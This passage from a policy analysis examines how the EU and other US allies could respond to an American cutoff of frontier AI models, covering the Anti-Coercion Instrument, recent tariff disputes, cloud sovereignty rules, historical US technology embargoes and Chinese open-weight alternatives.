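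The instrument works better against a threat than against a cutoff that comes without warning, as Lutnick's order did. If Washington threatened to cut off access unless the EU changed a law, the EU could complete the whole procedure while the threat was pending. Its response would then apply from the day Washington carried out the threat. That would make the response nearly automatic, and American officials would know the measures in advance.

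The regulation also provides the assurance a deterrent needs, because the Commission must suspend its measures if the other country suspends the coercion. It must end them once the coercion has ended and the country has paid any damages the EU requested.

The votes may be a bigger obstacle than the deadlines. To find that coercion exists, the Council needs a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland together have about 37 per cent of the population, so they could block a finding. Ireland would have a particular reason to hesitate, because many American technology companies run their European business from there.

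A committee of national officials then votes on the response, again by qualified majority. If there is no qualified majority for or against the measures, the Commission cannot adopt them at that stage, but it can take them to an appeal committee.

CSIS predicted in 2025 that the instrument would probably go ahead if the Commission chose to trigger it. More recent evidence gives less reason for confidence. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, a research group, examined 27 episodes of economic coercion against EU countries since 2016. The broadest episode affected seven member states, and twelve members did not appear in the data. In none of these episodes could the countries under pressure have won the vote by themselves.

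By contrast, a ban on all foreign users would hurt all 27 EU members at once. But the Commerce Department could still split their vote with an approved list like Lutnick's.

GTPO proposes that the Commission alone should decide whether coercion exists, while governments would vote only on the response. This would stop governments from blocking a case before anyone had proposed a penalty, but it would do less to convince Washington that they would approve one. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, also argue that the main obstacle is political. The Commission plans to present a scheme in December to support member states that face coercion or retaliation, which could make exposed governments more willing to vote for countermeasures.

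### What the EU could restrict

The regulation lists ten groups of measures. The EU can raise customs duties, restrict imports and exports, limit foreign investment, or keep companies out of its financial markets. The export measures can cover goods already under export control, so they could in principle include ASML's machines.

Four of the other options matter most for technology companies:

- **Services.** The EU could restrict the sale of American cloud, advertising or software services. It can reach subsidiaries based in Europe if the measures would otherwise fail, which matters because American companies do much of their European business through them.
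- **Procurement.** Public bodies could exclude American bidders, or mark down their scores by a set percentage.
- **Investment.** The EU could stop American companies from buying European firms or building new facilities, although it would then lose the data centres they had planned.
- **Intellectual property.** It could limit the protection of American patents or copyrights, or the money their owners make from them. European companies might benefit from this, but it would not restore their access to a model.

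Any measure the EU chooses must be proportionate to the injury it has suffered and may not exceed it. This caps C in the earlier inequality, the harm that retaliation does to the United States. A month without two models might justify only a modest response, while the loss of all American AI services could justify a very large one. The EU could not lawfully threaten to close its whole market over a small restriction, and Washington would know this.

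### The 2025 tariff deal

The EU prepared countermeasures against US tariffs in 2025 but suspended them. On 9 April, member states approved duties on about €21 billion of American goods in response to President Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs. Trump paused most of his wider tariffs the same day, and the EU paused its response the next day. In July he threatened a 30 per cent tariff on European goods, and on 24 July member states approved a longer list covering €93 billion of American exports, including aircraft and soybeans.

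Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached a deal three days later at his golf resort in Turnberry, Scotland. Washington set a 15 per cent tariff on most European goods. The EU promised to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also suspended the €93 billion list for six months.

The list may have helped to bring the tariff down from 30 to 15 per cent. But Japan, which had prepared no comparable retaliation, got the same rate five days before the EU did, so the main tariff is not evidence that the list improved the EU's terms.

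In *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?*, Besch and Varma (2026) attribute the EU's restraint partly to security. European governments wanted to keep American protection and keep Washington involved in talks on ending the war in Ukraine. Retaliation might have put both at risk, so R, the damage from counter-retaliation, went well beyond trade. The same worry would arise if the EU threatened American technology companies over access to AI.

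### Canada's digital services tax

American firms turned to Washington for help over Canada's tax on digital companies. Parliament had approved a 3 per cent tax on the revenue large technology companies earned from Canadian users, backdated to 2022. The first payments, including about $2 billion from American companies, were due on 30 June 2025.

American technology companies had lobbied against Canada's digital services tax for years. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax and said he would set a new tariff within a week. Canada dropped the tax two days later, hours before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed.

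Canada was badly placed to resist because it sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. It gained little from conceding. Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 per cent on 1 August and broke off the talks again in October over a television advertisement.

Canada had not introduced the tax to reverse an American restriction, so the tax's opponents could only ask Washington to get it removed. If the EU taxed American companies during an AI cut-off, opponents of that tax could also ask Washington to end the cut-off. But Washington's success with Canada would encourage them to press for the tax's removal first, particularly if they thought the EU would give in as quickly.

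### The Greenland tariff threat

On 17 January 2026 Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on eight European countries, six of them in the EU, starting on 1 February. He said it would rise to 25 per cent in June and stay until there was a deal for the US to buy Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. This explicit demand made the tariff fit the EU's definition of coercion much better than Lutnick's order did.

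President Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The duties on the €93 billion list were also due to take effect in early February unless the EU extended their suspension. On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump dropped the tariffs after announcing the outline of an agreement with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte.

Besch and Varma give three reasons for the retreat: the EU's threat to trigger the instrument, a fall in the markets, and weak support among Americans for Trump's plans.

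The most believable part of the European threat was the €93 billion retaliation list. Member states had already voted for it, so it would take effect without further action. The EU could also have used the Anti-Coercion Instrument against American services, where the potential losses were larger, but it had not formally started the procedure. The threat may have mattered mainly because it showed that Europe might not settle as it had at Turnberry.

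American shares fell by about 2 per cent on 20 January, the first trading day after the announcement, losing more than $1 trillion in value. Besch and Varma say the threat to use the instrument crashed the markets, but its effect is hard to separate from that of Trump's own tariffs. The loss was far larger than the value of the American goods on the EU's list, so investors must have feared something wider. A sharp fall in Japanese government bonds also unsettled markets that day. In April 2025 Trump had paused tariffs after trouble in the bond market, before any new European duties took effect, so markets can influence him without much help from Europe.

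**American opinion.** In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken before the tariff threat, only 17 per cent of Americans approved of the effort to acquire Greenland. This helps explain why giving way did Trump so little political harm at home, but not why he gave way when he did, since opinion hardly had time to change in the four days after the threat.

The timing suggests that the markets were the most immediate cause of Trump's backing down, with the European threat adding to investors' fears. The public record doesn't show whether he would have backed down without that threat. Still, the episode is the best recent sign that preparing to retaliate can help the EU, and it contrasts with the outcome at Turnberry.

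Besch and Varma acknowledge that Europe would face a harder test over a demand with real American support, such as one about China. An AI restriction meant to keep a dangerous model from Chinese intelligence could be one example. But markets might react quickly in that case too, because American share prices depend heavily on technology companies and investors would start to price in lost European sales long before the EU finished its procedure.

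### The cost to European users

One objection to closing the market is that it would deepen the loss it is meant to prevent. If Washington cut off one frontier model and the EU responded by banning American cloud services, European companies would lose both. About three-quarters of listed European firms rely on American technology, according to a report by the Future of Technology Institute that Besch and Varma cite. In Ireland, Finland and Sweden, more than 90 per cent of firms use American cloud providers.

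This makes the threat of a complete ban hard to believe. The EU would bear K, the direct cost of retaliation, at once, while any benefit would depend on Washington's response. The regulation also requires the Commission to minimise harm to European businesses and to consider whether they have other suppliers, and many have no other supplier of cloud services.

The EU could reduce the cost by choosing other targets.

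Europe could also target other sectors by putting duties on American farm goods, cars or aircraft. This would not disrupt Europe's computing, and importers can often find substitutes. The affected companies would have no direct interest in AI, but their members of Congress might still press the White House to settle. EU governments have shown they can agree on such targets by approving a €93 billion list of American goods for retaliatory tariffs. But Washington could respond with tariffs on European goods, and Europe exports more goods to the United States than it imports from there.

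**Taxes.** A levy on American digital companies would reduce their profits without cutting off their customers. A 5 per cent levy on the three large cloud companies would raise about €7 billion a year if their European revenue reached €140 billion. The companies would probably pass some of it on to customers, as Google did when it charged advertisers extra to cover Canada's tax. CSIS lists heavy taxes among the EU's options, but the regulation does not explicitly mention taxes on services, so the Commission would have to justify a levy as a measure affecting trade in services.

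**Public procurement.** Governments could exclude American companies from new contracts while still letting private customers buy from them. Meyers reports that member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with the large American cloud providers. That is a small part of the European market, so governments could bear to carry out the threat, but it would put limited pressure on the companies. Governments would still have to find other suppliers for the work.

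The EU could restrict new contracts with US companies first and extend the restrictions to existing contracts a year or two later. Customers would have time to move their data, and Washington could end the dispute before the costs became severe. But American companies could use the same time to restructure their European subsidiaries or lobby for retaliation.

These options make the threat easier to carry out, but most also make it smaller. Meyers argues that Europe's technological dependence is so one-sided that a hostile American administration has little need to consider Europe's response. That argument is persuasive for technology alone, but less so once the EU can choose targets across its whole trade with the United States, including goods that American politicians care about and Europeans can buy elsewhere.

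### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU is also considering permanent conditions for selling cloud services to its governments. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) proposes that public bodies assess how much harm a foreign government could do by interrupting a service or obtaining its data, then choose a provider with the right level of protection. The Commission presented the proposal on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's order.

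The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four levels of assurance.

| Level | Main conditions | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider is established in the EU and normally keeps its equipment and customers' data there | Yes, subject to conditions on security |
| 2 | Its staff are also in the EU, and auditors check its protection against foreign interference | Only if it can show that Washington could not interrupt the service |
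| 3 | Its staff are EU citizens, and no foreign country or company controls it | Only if the Commission makes an exception for its home country |
| 4 | No foreign country or company controls the provider or its software | No |

Level 2 deals with the problem Lutnick's order exposed. A foreign-owned provider must show that its owner cannot make it comply with foreign sanctions, embargoes or similar orders, unless European or national law accepts them. An American parent would have to separate the European service enough that a European operator could run it alone. The levels don't apply to hardware, so even a level 4 provider could use Nvidia's processors.

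Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* points out that the level a provider can reach depends less on its engineering than on its ownership and home country. American business groups object to this. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, sets out its objections in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce's *Europe’s Tech Sovereignty Gamble* (Heiber, Torres and Bradley, 2026) warns that the act would sideline trusted American providers and raise costs. A month later, the Chamber's *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026) added that it would weaken the partnership behind transatlantic security.

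CCIA also commissioned a study that put the cost at €115 billion over ten years, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026). That averages €11.5 billion a year, more than the value of the government cloud agreements that Meyers counts. The estimate covers companies as well as governments, so it appears to describe a much wider move away from American providers than the proposal requires.

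The Commission expects the act to exclude non-EU providers from 1 to 10 per cent of government cloud contracts. If the €10.8 billion of known agreements is representative, American companies would lose about €110 million to €1.1 billion of business. Meyers thinks American companies might find most of the requirements easier to meet than smaller European companies would. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, likewise expects the act to do more to preserve the status quo than to reduce dependence.

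The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still describes the act as a proposal. Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before it can become law, and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expects the four levels to be one of the main points of dispute. Most of the rules would apply within a year of publication.

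The act's restrictions would apply however Washington behaved, which limits their value as a deterrent. The exception at level 3 is more useful. Meyers expects the United States to be among the countries the Commission trusts, and the Commission could make that status depend on reliable access to American AI. Washington would then risk some of its companies' sales to European governments each time it cut off a European customer. But the Commission has defended the act as protection against disruption and foreign access to data, and openly using it to bargain would weaken that defence.

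## How allies answered earlier US refusals to share technology

Allies have also responded to American restrictions by developing their own version of what Washington withheld. Since 1945 the United States has restricted its allies' access to atomic information, large computers, enriched uranium and satellite parts. It relaxed its position in all four disputes, usually after the ally had a working substitute or had already achieved what Washington was trying to prevent. But the main concessions took eleven to seventeen years, and each has at least one plausible explanation besides the ally's progress.

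### Atomic information, 1946 to 1958

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, and in 1943 the British and American governments secretly promised not to use the weapon against anyone without each other's consent. Few members of Congress knew of this agreement when they voted on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which ended most of the partnership. The Act banned the exchange of information even on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

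Britain's main bargaining asset was uranium ore, and the richest known source was in the Belgian Congo. In a 1944 agreement published by the U.S. State Department, Belgium gave the American and British governments first refusal on the colony's uranium during an initial contract and for ten years afterwards. By late 1947 Britain had stockpiled about 3,200 tons, while the Americans needed more ore for their bombs. British officials also hoped to control access to newly discovered reserves in South Africa.

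The United States, Britain and Canada reached a deal in January 1948. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Lovett told a congressional committee that Britain had given up its say over the use of the bomb. The United States would receive all the Congo's uranium production for two years, another 250 tons already on its way to Britain, and most of the British stockpile. In return, the three countries would exchange some information, under terms Lovett called "heavily loaded in our favor" because the Americans would learn more than they shared.

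According to Lovett, the British negotiators arrived with orders not to ship any of their ore stockpile. The Americans told them that no part of the Western world could feel secure if US bomb production suffered, and the negotiators went home to consult and came back ready to agree. Washington badly needed the ore, but Britain relied on American bombs for protection, so withholding it would have weakened Britain's own defence. Once Britain had shipped the ore, it could no longer use it to bargain.

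Belgium did little better, although the 1944 agreement promised it a share in any commercial use of energy from its ore. In 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall told his embassy in Brussels, in confidence, that the American objection in talks about the agreement rested mainly on the McMahon Act. Time's *Atomic Age Pure Science* reports that when a Communist senator asked what was happening to the Congo's uranium, Premier Paul-Henri Spaak could say only that the wartime agreement still applied. By 1951 Belgium also wanted to discuss money for its own atomic programme. The U.S. State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom* records that the two governments expressed sympathy for Belgium's interests but had reservations about its wider demands. Belgium signed a civil cooperation agreement with Washington in 1955, after Congress had allowed such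 agreements with friendly countries in general.

British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. Three years later, the British and American governments were still discussing whether Britain should build the expensive plant it needed or rely on American facilities, according to a February 1950 news report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. That month British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and the talks collapsed. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, but this did not restore the partnership. When Congress loosened the Act in 1954, it still barred the exchange of weapon designs.

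Congress allowed that exchange in July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement at once. The usual rival explanation is the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite on 4 October 1957. Three weeks later, President Dwight Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test came on 8 November, after that promise, so Sputnik explains the timing better.

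Britain regained access to American nuclear weapon designs because it had developed a substitute, its own weapons programme. Congress restricted the exchange of designs to allies that had already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons, and in 1958 only Britain qualified.

### Computers for the French bomb, 1964 to 1976

France did not get the same treatment after building its own bomb. It first tested one in February 1960, with about four times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the French weapons scientist Billaud. But President Charles de Gaulle wanted nuclear forces outside NATO's control, which Washington opposed. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), the White House told officials to withhold equipment and information that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French programme.

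Officials soon had to apply the order to two French requests. One was for 63 kilograms of uranium-235, under an agreement the two countries had signed in 1959. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk recommended supplying it. He thought a refusal would cause the French only minor inconvenience, but that they would probably see it as breaking a firm commitment. The other request was for two computers, which Washington had not promised to supply. Rusk thought that decision depended largely on whether a refusal would slow the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade. The written agreement made refusing the uranium more damaging for Washington, although the uranium was no less useful for weapons.

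The United States refused to license a large computer for France in May 1965, according to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013), although some accounts date the refusal to 1966. The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) wanted the most powerful American machines, including the Control Data 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that let the CEA buy large computers for civil research but barred its weapons division from buying them. The CEA received a 6600 in October 1967 and a large IBM machine in 1968.

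This first concession came before France had any computer of its own to replace the American ones. The French government had only just launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build up a national computer industry. It did so partly because of the embargo and partly because the American company General Electric had taken control of France's leading computer maker, Machines Bull, in 1964.

The plan did little for the weapons scientists. The company it created, CII, concentrated on medium-sized computers for business and administration. Mounier-Kuhn describes its plans for a large machine, the P4, as very vague. CII also built some of its early computers under an American licence. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the programme's archives, finds that the government had wanted to create a normal industrial business but became its funder, entrepreneur and customer. CII never came close to competing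 with IBM. A joint venture with the West German company Siemens and the Dutch company Philips collapsed in 1975, and the next year CII merged with the French subsidiary of the American computer company Honeywell.

Meanwhile, French buyers kept choosing American machines. By 1969 France had 148 large computers, more than any other European country, and Control Data alone had installed 32 machines there.

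But the embargo didn't stop France from testing a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. Billaud attributes earlier delays partly to a lack of government support until 1966, and says a tip from a foreign source sped up the final stage. If he is right, lack of access to computers was not the main obstacle.

Washington then relaxed the embargo in stages. In March 1971 President Richard Nixon allowed France to import more powerful computers, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971). Under the new limit set in Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1971), France would have to give special assurances only for machines that could move more than 200 million bits of data a second between their parts.

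France then asked for a Control Data 7600 for the weapons division itself. Kissinger recommended approval in May 1976, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that the French programme was now so advanced that a refusal would achieve little. Refusing might slow the French somewhat, but they could try to combine several smaller American computers they already owned. France's success with its bomb had therefore made the embargo nearly pointless, even though France had failed to build a rival computer.

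There are good reasons to doubt that France's own progress was the main reason Washington decided to help. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* shows that Nixon decided to aid the French missile programme after meeting President Georges Pompidou in February 1970. He and Kissinger thought a stronger French force would improve the West's position against the Soviet Union. By 1973 Kissinger also hoped to use nuclear aid to stop Europe uniting as a bloc against the United States. Washington might have helped for these reasons even if the French programme had been less advanced.

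American companies applied pressure too. The US government had advised IBM in 1974 not to pursue a computer sale to the French weapons programme, so IBM protested when it learned of Control Data's deal. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt proposed approving one large computer and letting France choose the supplier. Other officials wanted France, in return, to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought France was extremely unlikely to agree, because the treaty was a much larger issue than one computer.

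### Enriched uranium and Euratom, 1978 to 1995

Most nuclear power stations use enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Until the early 1970s, American plants enriched nearly all the uranium for Western reactors. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (*Public Law 95-242*, 1978), the U.S. Congress promised reliable supplies to countries with effective policies against the spread of nuclear weapons, but also set stricter conditions for exports.

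One condition gave Washington a veto over reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel and so can supply material for bombs. The United States had no such veto in its agreements with Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, and the Act required the president to try to renegotiate them.

Euratom missed the Act's first deadline for agreeing to talks, so Washington stopped licensing fuel exports to the Community in April 1978. It resumed that summer, after the Community agreed to talk. According to *Message to the Congress on Nuclear Cooperation With EURATOM* (Clinton, 1995), the Act let exports continue until March 1980. After that, the president could extend cooperation a year at a time if ending it would seriously harm non-proliferation or American security. Presidents Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton extended it sixteen times in a row. The two sides held 21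 rounds of talks between 1978 and 1991, and then 11 formal negotiating sessions by February 1995.

Europe could hold out partly because by then it depended less on American enrichment. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to build enrichment plants together, and their company, Urenco, was producing commercially by the late 1970s. France founded Eurodif with Italy, Spain and Belgium in 1973, and the company's large plant in southern France began production in 1979.

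Neither company was a response to the 1978 Act. European governments already wanted a secure supply, and the United States had stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974 because its plants were fully booked. So the substitutes were ready, or nearly ready, when the dispute began. If the Europeans had started building only after the 1978 halt, they would probably have had to wait until the mid-1980s for a substitute.

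The European plants are a weaker explanation for the first waiver. In March 1980 Eurodif had only recently started up, and many European reactors still relied on American contracts. Clinton gave other reasons for continuing cooperation, saying that a cut-off would "eliminate any chance of progress" in the negotiations and cause serious problems in wider relations with Europe. During the Cold War, a president had strong reasons to avoid a breach with NATO allies. A cut-off would also have done little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since Britain and France already had them and inspectors monitored civil nuclear material in the other members. American suppliers would also have lost business. The European plants probably mattered more in later years, as Europe's need for American fuel declined.

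Congress had designed the Act to make a cut-off automatic unless the president intervened, but each waiver made the threat less credible. The threat became more serious as the old agreements neared their expiry on 31 December 1995, because a presidential waiver could not extend them. Early in 1994 the European Commission suggested exempting a new agreement from some of the Act's conditions. Secretary of State Warren Christopher replied in June that the administration would not grant such exemptions.

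Euratom and the United States signed a new agreement on 7 November 1995, according to Nuclear Monitor's *US* (1995). Their *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996) took effect on 12 April 1996, more than three months after the old agreements had expired.

Under the compromise, Washington obtained a formal right to approve reprocessing but gave European plants long-term approval in advance. Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2022) objects to such long-term approvals, arguing that Congress wanted these rights "secured, not given away". By that standard, Euratom kept most of what it had been defending.

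### Satellite parts after 1999

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Engineers from American companies joined the investigation, and members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice had helped China improve its missiles. Congress responded by placing all commercial satellites and their parts, from 1999, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American export rules for weapons.

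China was the main concern, but the rules also affected allies. If a French company put one American part in a satellite, it needed Washington's permission to export the whole satellite. This applied even if the part was worth very little, because ITAR had no *de minimis* exemption.

In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly built without parts controlled under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) explained that foreign manufacturers hesitated to buy American parts because the supplier could not promise that Washington would allow the finished satellite to be re-exported.

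American companies had an interest in showing that the rules were hurting them, and estimates of the damage varied widely.

| Who made the estimate | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force researchers, 2007 | US share of satellite manufacturing | 63% in 1996–98, 41% in 2002–05 |
| Aerospace Industries Association | US share of satellite sales | 75% in 1995, 25% in 2005 |
| US Air Force researchers, 2007 | Foreign sales lost to licensing problems, 2003–06 | $2.35 billion |
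| Aerospace Industries Association | Satellite revenue lost, 1999–2009 | $21 billion |
| Commerce Department, 2014 | Foreign sales lost to export controls, 2009–12 | $1 billion to $2 billion |

The industry association's estimate, reported in SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012), comes to about $1.9 billion a year, more than three times the annual loss in the Air Force study. Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, reported a loss of $20.8 billion a year, apparently mistaking the total for an annual figure.

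Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, doubts that the rules caused the fall in market share. The American share had recovered to 69 per cent by 2013, while the rules still applied. The industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order, so customers had ordered many of the satellites behind the high share of 1996–98 while earlier weapons controls were in force. The dot-com collapse after 2000 also hurt American satellite companies.

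He also questions whether the substitute really avoided controlled American parts. The best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite, the Spacebus 4000, contained some because suppliers such as Aeroflex had shipped them without the right licences. Its maker, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the line by 2013.

These are strong arguments against using market share as proof, but the rules may still have done harm. Hoffner accepts that the American share might have been higher without the rules. In the Commerce Department's survey, 257 respondents reported that export rules had encouraged foreign companies to avoid American parts or design them out. Later, officials who negotiated with the Dutch over ASML worried that the foreign direct product rule could have the same effect.

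The case for reform rested partly on lost sales and partly on the Defense and State Departments' conclusion that the strict rules achieved little because customers could buy equivalent technology elsewhere. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 close partners. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and refused or returned only 0.3 per cent, about six licences.

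In the defence act for 2013, Congress let the president relax the rules, and most of the changes took effect in November 2014. Allies could then obtain many satellites and parts without an individual licence and usually re-export them more easily. But the exemption did not cover China. A European satellite containing one specially designed American connector would still need a licence to go there, and Washington would presumably refuse it.

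Hoffner thinks this ban on China made the reform acceptable to Congress. He also points to defence cuts, which made American satellite companies more dependent on commercial customers. Breaking Defense describes years of lobbying by aerospace companies, unions and policy experts. There were few "ITAR-free" satellites, and some contained American parts, but they still helped these groups make their case. In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates cited the satellites as evidence that the rules were driving customers away. A substitute may therefore influence Washington before it fully works, if American officials believe in it.

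### How substitutes changed Washington's choices

| Case | US restriction | Ally's alternative | First easing | Main easing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic information | 1946 | British atomic bomb, 1952 | 1948, limited exchange | 1958, weapon designs |
| French computers | 1965 | No French supercomputer, but a hydrogen bomb in 1968 | 1966, civil use | 1976, Kissinger backs a sale for weapons work |
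| Enriched uranium | 1978 | Urenco and Eurodif, producing by 1979 | 1978, exports resume | 1995, long-term agreement |
| Satellite parts | 1999 | "ITAR-free" satellites, on sale from 2002 | 2014 | 2014 |

A substitute mainly reduces what Washington gains from a restriction (B in the earlier inequality). Refusing France a computer achieved less once France had a hydrogen bomb, just as the 1982 pipeline controls achieved less once European factories were delivering the equipment. The ally doesn't have to threaten anyone, so this effect doesn't depend on American officials believing a threat. A substitute may also make a restriction more costly for American companies, which lose sales to foreign competitors and then lobby for change.

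The cases do not prove that substitutes caused the concessions. France had a bomb for ten years before Nixon agreed to help, and Britain waited almost six years for help after its first test. The compromise of 1966 was reached without a substitute, and the first uranium waivers came before Europe could fully replace American supplies. Washington's wider relations with its allies also changed in each nuclear case. Four disputes are too few to show how often an ally would have regained access without building a substitute.

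Allies' substitutes also undermined some American aims more than others. In 1976, Kissinger thought trying to stop the French bomb programme would achieve little, because France was already well advanced. But in 2014, American officials still wanted to keep satellite technology from China, so they kept that restriction while easing the rules for allies. If Washington restricts an AI model for fear of leaks to China, an ally's own model will weaken the case for the restriction only if China could get similar capabilities from that model or elsewhere.

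Britain and Belgium gained much less from their uranium ore than Britain later gained from its weapons programme. Raw materials can provide strong leverage, as China's rare earths showed in 2025, but Britain and Belgium, unlike China, depended on American protection. They had also promised the United States access to the ore before the dispute began, and Washington expected new methods and sources to reduce its need for imports.

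Delay would hurt an ally that lost access to AI more than it hurt Britain. Britain needed almost six years to build an atomic bomb, but the bomb was still valuable when it was ready. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a newer version within months of the June order, so an ally that took six years to match Fable 5 would have a badly outdated model. Europe avoided a similar delay in replacing American enriched uranium because it had begun building its own enrichment plants several years before Washington stopped the exports.

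## What allies could use instead of American AI

An ally that lost American AI in December 2026 could download a Chinese open-weight model roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, or turn to smaller developers in Europe and Canada. Several allies could build a frontier model together, but this would take about two years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In practice, all of these options would still require American chips.

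| Option | Distance behind the best US models | Remaining dependence | Time to start after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight model | About 4 to 8 months | US-designed chips, Chinese updates | Days if prepared, months if not |
| Mistral or Cohere | Probably more than the Chinese models | US-designed chips, some US financing | Days for existing customers, much longer for a whole country |
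| Joint allied model | None, if it succeeds | About 3 million US-designed chips, US coding agents at first | About two years |

The starting times for existing models are rough estimates and assume that the ally already has enough chips.

### Chinese open-weight models

Estimates of the gap depend on the test. On the research group Epoch AI's general index of ability, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. CAISI, a Commerce Department body, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on nine benchmarks ranging from mathematics to software engineering. Two of the nine used questions that developers had not seen, which may explain part of the difference.

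The gap has narrowed in cybersecurity. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found two leading open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

Developers' own results can look better than independent ones. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, its published scores put the model ahead of Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). British and American officials then tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. They also tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models could use 20 of the flaws, on average, to make the software run any code they chose, while Kimi K3 couldn't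 do this with any of them (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Another Chinese model may have overcome that weakness by September. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

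Most companies don't need a model that can break into the Chrome browser. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. But all these results predate Fable 5.2, so the gap may be wider in December.

Chinese models are usually cheaper than American ones, but not always. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report and calls them "drastically cheaper" than the top American models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more.

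### Security risks and Chinese controls

A bank or ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own computers doesn't have to send data to China. But it can't easily check how the model will behave. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

The committee also describes attacks on several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks give banks a good reason to improve their defences but not to avoid DeepSeek, because attackers can download the model anyway. Washington would also find it awkward to tell allies that Chinese models are unusable, since the committee investigated their spread among American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash.

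Beijing may also restrict access to Chinese models. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new export limits with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. On 16 October the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not API access. An ally concerned about security would prefer the reverse, because its companies could freely send their data to servers in China but might need Chinese permission to run a new model safely at home.

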